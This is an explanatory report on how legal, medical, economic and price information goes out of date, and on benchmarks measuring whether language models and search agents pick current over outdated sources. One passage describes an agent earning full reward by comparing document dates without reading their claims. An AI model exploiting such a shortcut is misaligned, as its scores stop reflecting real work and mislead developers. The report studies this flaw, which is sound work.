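When a court overrules an old judgment, the text of that judgment stays unchanged. The evidence that it was overruled is in the later judgment, which the agent may never have retrieved. Lawyers find the later judgment with a citator, a database that lists the later decisions citing a case and shows how each one treated it.

The best-known American citators are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, all commercial products. According to Vanderbilt Library, a red stop sign in Shepard's means that a later court may have overruled or reversed the case, and an orange Q means that its validity is in question. A yellow triangle marks other negative treatment. For example, a later court may have criticised the case or distinguished it, which means it found the facts too different for the earlier ruling to apply. A distinguished case can still be good law, so an agent shouldn't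 drop a citation because of every warning.

Citators often disagree. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (Niedringhaus, 2019) reviews a study by Paul Hellyer of 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of three citators (Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite) labelled the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative. All three agreed on negative treatment in only 53 pairs, or 15%. Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite over two thirds. Niedringhaus also explains that one mistake can cause others in the records of related cases.

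The sample included only pairs that at least one citator had flagged, so the 15% doesn't measure agreement on cases in general or show how many negative treatments all three citators missed. In a small test of 30 New Jersey cases that later courts had expressly disapproved, Shepard's flagged 29, according to NJLLA's *Three citators*. Explicit disapproval is probably the easiest kind to detect, so the error rate could be much higher on subtler cases.

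More recently, LexisNexis (2025), which owns Shepard's, reported that KeyCite gave no flag to 82.1% of the cases in a comparison, while Shepard's gave no signal to 3.8%. These figures are weak evidence about accuracy, since a case that no court has criticised may have no flag.

An agent with access to a citator should use it to find the later decision, then read that decision, because the court may have overruled the case only on a point other than the one the report cites. An agent without access can search for later rulings that cite the case, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the ruling still stands.

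*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* points out that a binding court decision can change how a statutory provision operates without changing its text. If a constitutional court narrows a criminal offence, for example, the newest consolidated version of the statute may still have the old wording. An agent checking an important legal claim therefore has to search for rulings on the provision as well as amendments to it.

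### How models handle replaced law

Prior and colleagues tested whether models choose the right version of a German statute. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 312 questions about provisions whose wording had changed in a way that affected the answer, and experts checked the questions. Some had to be answered under a law that was amended after the model's training data ended. Others were about past events and had to be answered under the old version.

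In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law has accepted emails since 1 January 2025, but a model that relies on the earlier version would call it invalid. In another, a police officer orders a blood test on a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order is unlawful because the rule that would allow it only took effect that August. The question doesn't mention the change, so the model has to infer from the date that the earlier rule applies.

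The team tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Without sources, the models did very badly on the recent changes. Web search helped inconsistently, and the models tended to apply the newer law to questions about past events. The web search setting is the closest to a research agent's, and it shows that access to current pages doesn't ensure that a model chooses the right version.

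The models did much better when software chose the versions of each law for them. A model extracts the date of the events from the question, and before the model answers, the system removes every version that was not in force on that date. Prior and colleagues conclude that validity on the relevant date should be a strict requirement for legal sources, instead of one factor among many. Their method needs a dated archive of each law, which a research agent on the open web may not have.

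Finding a law's dates and applying them are separate skills. *LexKairos* (2026), another test of how models handle time in law, tests whether models can identify when a version took effect and which version was in force on a given date. Its other tasks combine statutes with the facts of a case. An agent could look up the law's dates correctly and still apply the wrong version because it misread when the events happened.

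Prior and colleagues describe an earlier test on overruled cases, *LLMs Overruled?*, in which models were much more accurate on modern cases than on nineteenth-century ones. Accuracy also fell as more time passed between a decision and the one that overruled it.

### How long a medical review stays current

Medical bodies often base clinical guidelines on systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question. A guideline can therefore go out of date when its publisher replaces it, or when new studies undermine those reviews and the publisher has not yet acted. A search for a newer guideline detects only the first case.

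The content time of a review is the date of its last search for studies, not its publication date. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes a programme that checked 24 reviews, which were published 3 to 17 months after their searches ended. A review published in January 2026 could therefore cover evidence only up to August 2024.

Estimates of how long reviews stay current vary widely. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a median of just under three years in fields where researchers publish a lot. If reviews expired at a constant rate, that would leave about 37% out of date within two years. But *PROTOCOL*, a plan for a study of publication delays, cites a study by Shojania and colleagues that found signs that only 11% of reviews were outdated within two years of their searches, and that 7% already were on publication. The estimates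 may cover different fields and define "outdated" differently, so a single cutoff age for all medical reviews would be a poor rule.

Updates to systematic reviews usually leave the conclusion unchanged. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 medical reviews that the international organisation Cochrane published in 2010. By June 2017, the reviewers had updated 293 of them (43%). Of the 204 updates that included a meta-analysis of the main outcome, 8 changed the conclusion. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites other studies in which 3% to 9% of updates changed the results and conclusions.

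An old review is therefore often still right. If a newer version exists, the agent should compare the conclusions and cite the newer one. If none exists, the review may still be outdated, because more than half of the 2010 reviews still had no update about seven years later. The agent can then search for large trials published since the review's last search.

### Medical answers that changed

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested whether models repeat medical conclusions that have since been replaced. They built MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions, from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini turned each abstract into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked a sample of 100 and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

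Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 (33%) of them. These 512 questions form a second dataset, MedChangeQA, and the annotators checked their verdicts by hand. One question asks whether long-term antibiotics help to prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2011 review called for better studies, but a 2019 review concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

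The 33% is much higher than the 3% to 9% in the studies of updates, partly because it counts questions instead of single updates, and Cochrane had reviewed some questions up to nine times. It also counts any change between the three verdicts, most commonly from "not enough information" to a definite answer.

Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory, and between 32.0% and 40.6% of their answers matched the outdated verdict:

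| Model | Answers with the outdated verdict |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% |

These figures are better evidence that the models didn't know the current answers than that they remembered outdated ones. A model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would match the outdated one about 33% of the time. Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts than against the new ones, but mostly by small margins.

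Other results support the explanation that models have memorized older research better. On the full dataset, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although the models' training data ran into 2023. Vladika and colleagues also searched the public training data of OLMo 2 and found that older reviews generally appeared more often than newer ones. They read the models' explanations and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict.

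All eight models date from January 2025 or earlier, and none could search. In a further test, adding the first PubMed result to the question improved the answers. But the first result may be an old version of a review, so a research agent would still have to check for a later one.

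## Statistics that are revised and prices that move

Statistical agencies also revise economic figures, sometimes within weeks. An agent has to distinguish a revised figure for the same period from a new figure for a later period. It should replace a figure that the agency has revised, but it can keep a figure for an earlier period, with its date, unless the question is about the latest period.

### US growth in the third quarter of 2026

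Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes an advance estimate of its growth about 30 days after each quarter ends, a second estimate after 60 days and a third after 90. For July to September 2026, the advance estimate of 29 October was 3.4% and the second estimate of 25 November was 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An agent that gives 3.4% on 5 December and cites the October release would pass a test of whether the source supports the claim, even though BEA replaced that figure ten days earlier.

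The releases on that page show what an agent would have found on four dates:

| Date of report | Growth in the second quarter of 2026 | Growth in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 1.5% | Not yet published |
| 15 October | 2.2% | Not yet published |
| 15 November | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 5 December | 2.2% | 4.3% |

BEA revised its figure for second-quarter growth between September and October. Between October and November, it kept that figure and added one for the third quarter. So "Growth in the second quarter was 2.2%" still holds in December, but "The latest growth figure is 2.2%" stopped being true on 29 October.

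The year matters as well. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, from BEA (2025), was also 4.3%. A December 2025 page with the sentence "The economy grew 4.3% in the third quarter" would match a claim about 2026 word for word, and a judge that doesn't know the page's date could accept the page as support.

An agent can also get an old figure from BEA's own website if it reads a stored copy of a page. One copy of BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), saved before the November revision, shows 3.4% at the top. It also gives the date of the next release as 25 November, so an agent writing on 5 December can tell from this date alone that the copy is probably out of date.

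### How much revisions matter

Agencies revise their estimates because complete data arrive late. Tax records can take months or years, as BEA (2026) explains, and an estimate delayed until they arrived would be of little use. BEA also revises past quarters every autumn and makes a more thorough update about every five years. The November revision came largely from new Bureau of Labor Statistics software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026).

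That revision of 0.9 percentage points was nearly twice the usual size. The advance estimate changes by an average of 0.5 points in either direction by the second estimate, and by about 1.2 points by the latest, according to BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023). Early estimates get the direction of growth right 95% of the time. An agent can therefore usually rely on the first figure to tell whether the economy grew, but not to report the rate to a decimal place.

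The other 5% can change whether an economy was in recession under the definition many journalists use, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. By the figures available in early 2024, US GDP fell in both the first and second quarters of 2022. Then BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) revised the second quarter from −0.6% to +0.3%, which left only one quarter of decline. By January 2026 the figure was +0.6%, according to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (A191RL1Q225SBEA)* (2026). An article from early 2024 that reported two quarters of decline was accurate by the official figures at the time, but its claim is now wrong.

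Revisions can also turn a reported job loss into a gain. The first estimate for September 2017, a month with two major hurricanes, was a loss of 33,000 American jobs. Later estimates showed gains of up to 38,000, according to *What can ALFRED do for you?* on The FRED Blog.

Some statistical series are revised far more often than others. In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) counted how many values were published for each month or quarter of several US series since 2000. The average was 1.9 for the unemployment rate, 5.0 for the consumer price index, 10.3 for real GDP and 12.9 for the number of jobs. These counts seem to include the first release, because a series that is never revised scores 1. A checker could therefore give priority to claims about GDP and jobs.

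### Querying a vintage archive

Economists call the set of figures available on a given date a vintage. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, part of the US central bank, runs a free database of economic statistics called FRED and an archive of its past vintages called ALFRED. For January 1990, ALFRED holds both the 5.3% unemployment rate that the government reported that February and the 5.4% rate that replaced it in March 1996.

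Agyekum and Obese define the lookup with a simple rule. If t is the period and τ is the date of interest, then

y(t, τ) = the value for t in the latest vintage released on or before τ

For growth in the third quarter of 2026, y is 3.4% when τ is 5 November and 4.3% when τ is 5 December.

Suppose a checker wants to test the claim of 3.4% in a report dated 5 December 2026. It could proceed as follows:

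1. **Find the series.** The code for real GDP growth at an annual rate is A191RL1Q225SBEA. Related series have similar names, so the checker should compare the units with the claim.
2. **Set the date of knowledge.** A request to the database has two optional settings, realtime_start and realtime_end, which FRED's *Real-Time Periods* describes. The checker sets both to 2026-12-05 and asks for the third quarter, which FRED files under 1 July. The result should be 4.3.
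3. **Look for the claimed value in older vintages.** With both settings at 2026-10-29, the result should be 3.4. The agent therefore quoted a real estimate that BEA has since replaced. If no vintage contains the number, the agent may have made it up or used a different measure.
4. **Find the date of the change.** A further request, which SAS describes in the manual for its statistical software, lists a series' vintage dates. The list leaves out releases in which no data changed, so it shows when figures changed and not when the agency last confirmed them.
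5. **Look for a newer period.** This step is necessary only if the claim contains a word like "latest" or "now".

The second step is easy to get wrong because both settings default to today's date. FRED's stated reason is that most users want the best current figure. If a developer rescored the December report in January 2027 with the default settings, the checker would use any revision published on 23 December, the date BEA's *Release Schedule* lists for the third estimate. It could then mark the agent down for missing a figure that hadn't been published when the agent wrote the report.

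Sometimes the old vintage is the right one to cite. A report on why a central bank raised interest rates on 10 November 2026 should give growth as 3.4%, the figure officials had at the time. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has a second archive that serves the same purpose. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) uses it to test whether a method could have detected past recessions from the data available then. For a country without such an archive, a checker can compare the statistics office's dated press releases.

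### Changes of definition and base year

Two correct figures can disagree because they measure different things. Several numbers could all pass for US growth in the third quarter of 2025:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Change from the previous quarter, after inflation | 1.1% |
| The same change at an annual rate | 4.4% |
| Change from the same quarter a year earlier, after inflation | 2.3% |
| Change from the previous quarter at an annual rate, before removing inflation | 8.2% |

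The first three figures follow from an index in FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index) (A191RA3Q086SBEA)* (2026). The index rose 1.1% in the quarter, from 121.206 to 122.510. The annual rate is the growth that would result if this pace continued for four quarters, which is (122.510 / 121.206)⁴ − 1, or 4.4%. The 8.2% comes from BEA's first estimate. American news reports usually give the annual rate and British ones usually give the quarterly change, so an agent that compares the two directly could make US growth look four times as fast as it was.

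Changing the reference year causes a similar problem. Real GDP measures output at the prices of one reference year, so that inflation doesn't look like growth. When the agency moves to a newer reference year, every past level changes, even if nobody has learned anything new about the economy. According to the FRED Blog, US GDP had eight comprehensive updates between 1991 and 2023, and each changed the reference year.

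Suppose an old page gives last year's real GDP as 20,000 billion in 2012 dollars, and a new page gives this year's as 22,400 billion in 2017 dollars. Comparing the two figures suggests growth of 12%. But last year's real GDP was 21,900 billion in 2017 dollars, so it actually grew by 2.3%. Both pages are accurate, and the error comes only from comparing figures in different years' dollars. An agent should take both levels from the same vintage.

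Published research may make this mistake too. Agyekum and Obese report that revisions changed yearly GDP growth by as much as 15.1 percentage points and one measure of yearly inflation by as much as 11.1. These figures are implausibly large next to BEA's revisions to quarterly growth, which average about 1.2 points, and probably come from comparing levels with different base years.

A change in data collection can also look like a change in the world. In November 2021, the property website Realtor.com changed how it reported the number of American homes for sale, as The FRED Blog notes. An agent that compares figures from before and after that month should look for a version of the series that uses one method throughout, or tell the reader that the method changed.

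### Prices, fees and specifications

Market prices are seldom revised, but new ones constantly replace them. In Agyekum and Obese's data, the only series that was never revised after publication was the gap between the interest rates on two kinds of US government bond. Yesterday's closing price is still correct for yesterday, but it can't be used as today's price.

An online shop can list a laptop at £499 in the morning and £549 in the evening. If such prices change once a day on average, then by the constant-rate formula the morning price has only a 61% chance of still holding 12 hours later. The shop overwrites the old price, so a reader who clicks on the agent's link in the evening will find a different number and may think the agent invented the first one. The agent should save the page, or at least the passage with the price, along with the time it read it.

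A price also depends on where the buyer is. Many online shops use the visitor's IP address to choose which country, currency and stock to display. If a user in Leeds asks about a price and the agent runs in Virginia, the agent may see American prices. It should set the delivery country and check the currency, since "$" alone could mean American, Canadian or Australian dollars.

Comparing prices in two countries requires checking whether they include tax, as well as converting the currency. Suppose a laptop costs €1,200 in Germany and $1,149 in the United States, and a euro is worth $1.15. The German price converts to $1,380, which looks 20% higher. But it includes 19% value added tax, while American prices usually exclude sales tax. Without the tax, the German price is €1,008, or about $1,160, which is only 1% higher. The agent should also record the date of the exchange rate.

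For a share price or exchange rate, a direct data feed is better evidence than an article. A feed usually supplies the number with a time, a currency and a code for the exact item, and software can query it again when the report is ready. A journalist copies the number once and may round it or leave out the time. For a shop price, the closest equivalent is the seller's listing or product database. A review gives only the price when the reviewer looked, and a manufacturer's recommended price may differ from what any shop charges.

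Free share price feeds often run about 15 minutes late, and a feed that fails can keep returning its last value, so the checker should read the price's timestamp as well as the time of its request. Recorded past prices can also change after a stock split. If a share closes at $500 and the company later splits every share into four, most databases will then show the old closing price as $125. An article that gives $500 and a feed that gives $125 are both right, much as two GDP figures with different base years can both be right.

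Official fees and bank charges change less often, usually on an announced date. The agent should look for the date the fee takes effect, as with the passport fee, and check which customers it applies to.

A product's specifications can change while its name stays the same. A manufacturer may fit a different processor in another country, replace a component halfway through the year, or add a feature through a software update. A review that was accurate for last year's model may therefore be wrong about the one now on sale. An agent should check that the source and the claim refer to the same full model number, region and, for software, version.

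### What models remember of changing figures

Looking up a figure is safer than relying on a model's memory. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model without web access, for quarterly US statistics going back to the 1940s. Its answers were fairly accurate for unemployment and inflation but missed many of the swings in GDP growth. Its GDP answers also blended first estimates with later revisions, whichever the researchers requested. For the third quarter of 2026, such a blend might be 3.9%, a figure BEA never published. This probably happens because much of a model's training text doesn't make clear which vintage a number belongs to, so a newer model could easily have the same problem.

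Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026), in *ChatMacro*, collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them "largely inaccurate and stale". When they instead prompted it to simulate forecasts of past periods, the forecasts were comparable to those from standard methods. A test on old data can therefore make a model seem better informed about the present than it is.

Neither study measured how often AI answers contain an outdated price or fee. Full Fact found several chatbots giving an outdated figure for asylum seekers' weekly allowance, but one question isn't enough to estimate a general error rate.

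### Wording for dated figures

A report should give a statistic's value and unit, the period it covers, the date it was released and the date the agent accessed it. A sentence on US growth could read: "After inflation, US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's second estimate, released on 25 November 2026 (accessed 5 December 2026)."

The period identifies the quarter the figure describes, and the release date identifies the vintage. The access date shows how recently the agent looked, so someone reading the report in January will know to check for a newer estimate. If the text becomes crowded, the access date can go in the citation. For example, the St. Louis Fed's online library includes the release and access dates in its citation for the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026), where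 the title names the estimate.

A shop price seldom has a release date, so the time of access has to serve as the release date too. The agent also needs to name the seller and the place and say whether tax is included, as in "The manufacturer's online shop listed the laptop at €1,200, including tax, for delivery in Germany at 9:10 a.m. Berlin time on 5 December 2026." This sentence will still be true if the price goes up by the evening, and the reader can see why the page now shows a different number.

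## How well models choose between old and new versions of a fact

An agent that searches for a fact that has changed will often retrieve both the old and new versions. It then has to choose which to report, and models often fail at this even when they have the right page.

### Why a search returns both versions

Many search systems convert the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent their meaning. They then rank each passage by its similarity to the question:

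similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of the passage. The question "How many people does Corran Pumps employ?" contains the company and the topic but not the answer. "Corran Pumps employs 1,200 people" and "Corran Pumps employs 850 people" differ only in the number, so they match the question about equally well. *TEMPS* (2026), a method for adding dates to this kind of search, describes the same problem with terms of office: a passage about the wrong period is just as relevant to the topic as one about the right period.

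*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often similarity search ranks an outdated version of a fact first. It used 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for, with one sentence for each version. An outdated version came first for 53% of the questions and the current one for 46%. For 97% of the questions, the top five results included both. StaleBench tests an agent's memory of stored facts, not web search, but similar wording between versions causes the same problem on the web.

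### What outdated text does to an answer

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a large test from monthly copies of Wikipedia:

1. Software compares two copies of each article and finds the sentences that changed.
2. A small language model discards edits that don't change a fact. The team trained it on sentence pairs that people had checked, and it was right 96.8% of the time.
3. A larger model writes a question about each change, with the current answer and the outdated one. The two versions of the sentence serve as evidence.
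4. If the fact changes again in a later month, a model adds the new answer and the system marks the previous one as outdated.

By November 2024 this had produced 96,124 questions. The team also built a search engine that holds old and new copies of the articles. When it ignored dates, its top five results included the outdated document for 88% of questions and the current one for 87%. Giving older documents lower scores reduced these figures to 50% for the outdated document and 70% for the current one.

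To measure how much outdated passages harm answers, Ouyang and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for saying it didn't know and −1 for a wrong answer. The table compares two sets of seven passages, each including one with the current answer. In the first set, the other six are on a similar topic but don't help. The second set replaces one of those six with an outdated passage.

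| Model | Score without outdated passage | Score with outdated passage | Wrong answers without it | Wrong answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 63.9 | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 49.2 | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.2 | 33.4 | 4.6% | 20.9% |

One outdated passage did far more damage than several unhelpful ones, even though the prompt gave the current date and the date of each document and told the models to prefer the latest information.

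The order of the passages also mattered. When Llama 70B received only the current and outdated passages, it scored 84 with the newer one first and 61 with the older one first. Qwen 7B scored 8 with the newer one first and 62 with the older one first. Sorting the results by date therefore can't fix the problem for every model.

Finding only an outdated page was also worse than finding no relevant page. When the search found neither version, the models often replied that they didn't know. When it found only the outdated version, they often gave the old answer confidently. An agent that has found only the old Corran article is in the same position.

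These models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The old and new passages also come from the same article and are nearly identical, whereas outdated pages on the web vary much more.

### Questions that are hard to answer by searching

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 questions for *SealQA* for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. One asks which company most recently passed a market value of $1 trillion for the first time. When the team wrote the question, the answer was Broadcom, which passed that mark in December 2024, but a careless agent might pick Berkshire Hathaway, which passed it in August 2024.

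GPT-5 with web search answered 63.8% of the questions correctly, and 43.2% of the hardest 111. Search was only part of the difficulty, since GPT-4.1 answered 48% correctly and o3-mini 57% when the team gave them only pages that support the right answer. The team revised each question until several models repeatedly failed it, so these scores don't measure how often agents fail on ordinary questions. Five researchers with Google and 15 minutes per question averaged 39% on a sample of 50.

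### Current models on facts that change quickly

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, collected 144 questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks. They took 64 from SealQA, 49 from FreshQA and 31 from InfoDeepSeek, a set of questions that need several searches. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the models they tested, all set to reason at length:

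| Model | All questions, no search | All questions, with search | SealQA questions, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.4% | 58.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest overall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the hardest subset, by one question. The models didn't all use the same search tool, and the choice of tool can affect scores a lot. When GPT-5.4 used Tavily, a third-party service, instead of OpenAI's own search, it scored 41.0%, lower than its score with no search.

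*Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on all 254 SealQA questions. The model scored between 64.6% and 72.0%, depending on the software it used to read web pages, compared with 63.8% for GPT-5. These scores aren't comparable with the ones in the table because the full set includes questions whose answers never change. *Seer* (2026), a method that simulates the results of several possible actions before the agent takes one, raised an open 397-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the hardest SealQA questions from 31.5% to 40.5%. The SealQA answers have been public since 2025, so some of the improvement could come from models having already seen them. Conflicting search results still caused many errors in late 2026.

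### Two tests for finding the cause of a wrong answer

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the agent failed to find the current page or found it and used another one, so Hu and colleagues run two tests on each failure.

The retrieval test checks whether the agent found the evidence it needed. Software compares the addresses of the retrieved pages with those of the pages known to support the right answer. If they don't match, a judge checks whether the retrieved pages contain the same information. If they don't, the judge reads the agent's queries. Poor queries count as a "pre-retrieval" failure, and good queries that returned the wrong pages count as a "retrieval" failure.

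The post-retrieval test first reruns the model with only the pages that support the right answer. If the model still gets the question wrong, the failure is "interpretation", such as misreading a table. If it gets the question right, the test adds everything the agent originally retrieved and runs the model again. If the model now gets the question wrong, the failure is "distraction".

Suppose an agent retrieves both the old magazine article about Corran Pumps and the news of the factory closure, but writes 1,200. It passes the retrieval test. It answers 850 when given only the news of the closure, but 1,200 again when given both pages. The old article distracted it, so more searching would probably not have helped.

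Before running the tests, the team set aside answers that the judge had wrongly marked as incorrect, some of them because the reference answer had expired. A single failure could have a cause in both tests:

| Model | Problem with queries or retrieval | Problem after retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% of failures | 88.9% of failures |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1% of failures | 100% of failures |

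GPT-5.4 had found the evidence in about 72% of its failures, and Gemini in about 77%. Distraction was the main problem after retrieval, though interpretation errors became more common on the harder questions.

The samples are small, apparently 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, but the gap between the two columns is statistically significant for both models. Two people also reviewed 94 failures and almost always agreed with the automatic diagnosis. In the few exceptions, the automatic test had reported a retrieval failure although another retrieved page contained the same information, so the test slightly overcounts retrieval failures.

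### Adding different kinds of misleading pages

Live search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues also built a controlled version of the test. Each question comes with a fixed set of pages: the ones that support the right answer, plus up to 20 misleading ones. There are four kinds of misleading page:

- **Outdated:** a real page that was right earlier.
- **Irrelevant:** a real page that answers a slightly different question. For a question about who has won the most Album of the Year awards, it might give the record among performing artists only, leaving out engineers. The team preferred pages newer than the correct one.
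- **Republished:** an outdated page with a new date and the same claims.
- **Fabricated:** a copy of a correct page with the answer changed.

The team gave the republished and fabricated pages obviously suspicious addresses, such as totally-real-news.info. In one condition they hid all the addresses. GPT-5.4-mini, without web access, gave these results:

| Pages provided | Correct answers | Fall, in percentage points | Correct answers after filtering |
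|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | – | – |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 6.3 | 62.5% |
| With outdated and irrelevant pages | 55.6% | 15.3 | 52.8% |
| With all four kinds | 43.1% | 27.8 | 57.6% |
| With all four kinds, addresses hidden | 34.0% | 36.8 | 43.1% |

The number of misleading pages stayed roughly the same, so the extra losses come mainly from the kind of page. In separate checks on 64 questions, using 5 or 20 outdated pages made no significant difference, and neither did moving the correct page to the beginning, middle or end.

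Qwen3.8-27B lost almost the same amount as GPT-5.4-mini in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, which mixed outdated and irrelevant pages, it lost only 8.3 points. It is therefore uncertain how much irrelevant pages add to the loss. Even for GPT-5.4-mini, the extra loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 points.

The conditions with fake pages are harsher than most real searches because about half of their misleading pages are republished or fabricated. The fake pages may also have made some questions impossible to answer. Two people could identify the right answer to all 30 questions they checked, but nobody checked the other 114.

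### Why picking the newest document used to work

A model could pass earlier tests of this kind by choosing the newest document. Hu and colleagues found that almost every misleading document was older than the correct one in both HoH and LongSeal, a version of SealQA that supplies the documents.

Some tests of this choice may let a model do well just by picking the newest source. In HoH, the outdated passage comes from an earlier copy of the same Wikipedia article, so the current passage is always newer. For LongSeal, Pham and colleagues added pages from before 2023 to create conflicts with newer ones. StaleBench has the same weakness, as Murshed found that a simple rule puts the current fact first 99.6% of the time. The rule picks the latest sentence that mentions the person or organisation in the question.

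The rule fails on the real web in several of the cases described earlier. The newest page about a passport fee may give a fee that doesn't apply until next month, and an August 2026 page about Luckin Coffee repeated news of an appointment from 2021. If a developer trains an agent on data in which the newest document is always right, the agent can earn full reward by comparing dates without reading the claims. It will then do well on tests with the same flaw but badly on republished pages.

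HoH is still useful because the models it tested did badly even though they could have used the shortcut of comparing dates. But a high score on such a test would only show that a model can put dates in order.

### What filtering recovers

Hu and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the damage, and only filtering clearly helped. The model first checks whether each page meets every requirement in the question and seems trustworthy, then lists the pages worth keeping. In a second pass, it answers from those pages alone.

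With all four kinds of misleading page, filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 14.5 points when addresses were visible and 9.1 when they were hidden. It raised Qwen3.8-27B's by 15.9 and 8.4. The models could therefore judge the pages better than their first answers suggested, but they needed an explicit instruction to do so. Filtering didn't help GPT-5.4-mini when all the misleading pages were genuine, and its accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points. It also means reading all the pages, typically 40,000 to 60,000 tokens (word fragments), before starting on the answer. (For a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the paper gives two different filtering results for the same condition, 19.8% and 41.4%, so it's unclear whether filtering helped.)

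Ranking the pages by a formula worked less well. The team multiplied each page's relevance score by

w = 2^(−(Δ/365)²)

where Δ is the number of days between the page's date and the end of the year the question is about. A page dated a year before that point gets half the weight of a new one, and a page dated two years before gets a sixteenth. A republished page with a recent date gets almost full weight, so the formula can't catch it. With all four kinds of misleading page and visible addresses, GPT-5.4-mini got 40.3% right after ranking, compared with 43.1% without it.

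### Swapping dates and web addresses

To see what models base their choice on, Hu and colleagues swapped the pages' dates or web domains without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when they swapped the dates of the correct and outdated pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the domains of the correct and fake pages.

Hu and colleagues conclude, fairly, that models judge evidence by dates and sources more than by content. Relying on these labels isn't always a mistake. If two pages disagree about Corran's headcount and nothing in the text explains why, a careful person would also trust the newer page or the better-known publisher, and swapping the labels would mislead that person too. The reliance is more worrying when the text contradicts the labels, for example when a page dated 2026 describes last year's results as figures for 2023.

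Accurate dates can help a lot when the evidence is simple. In one of Murshed's tests, Qwen 2.5 14B, an older open model, answered 33% of questions correctly from a mix of old and new sentences without dates, and 98% when each sentence had its year beside it. The models in HoH also had dates but still did badly, perhaps because they had to read whole passages, which were dated by the document's last edit rather than by the time each fact refers to.

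### Measuring search and use separately

Murshed's experiment also shows why a developer can't judge an agent by its search results alone. For each of the 468 questions, two memory systems put the same sentence first, and it was the current version 98.9% of the time. A test of only the top result would therefore have rated the systems as equal. But one system had deleted the old versions, and the other had kept them lower in the results. Without dates, Qwen 2.5 14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly from the first system's results and 32.7% from the second's.

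Checking only the final answer also misses differences in the evidence an agent retrieves. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) tests one agent with three search services on 100 SealQA questions. The agent got 25, 25 and 26 right, but its first search returned text supporting the right answer for 24 questions with one service, 12 with another and 9 with the third.

A developer can separate the two skills with a simple formula. Let F be the share of questions for which the agent finds a current source, and U the share of those that it then answers correctly. If it never gets a question right without such a source, then

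accuracy = F · U

A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't identify which skill an agent needs to improve. An agent that finds the source 90% of the time and uses it correctly in 60% of those cases has an accuracy of 54%. An agent that finds it 60% of the time and uses it correctly in 90% of those cases has the same accuracy and gets the same average reward. The first agent needs practice with conflicting pages, while the second needs to search better.

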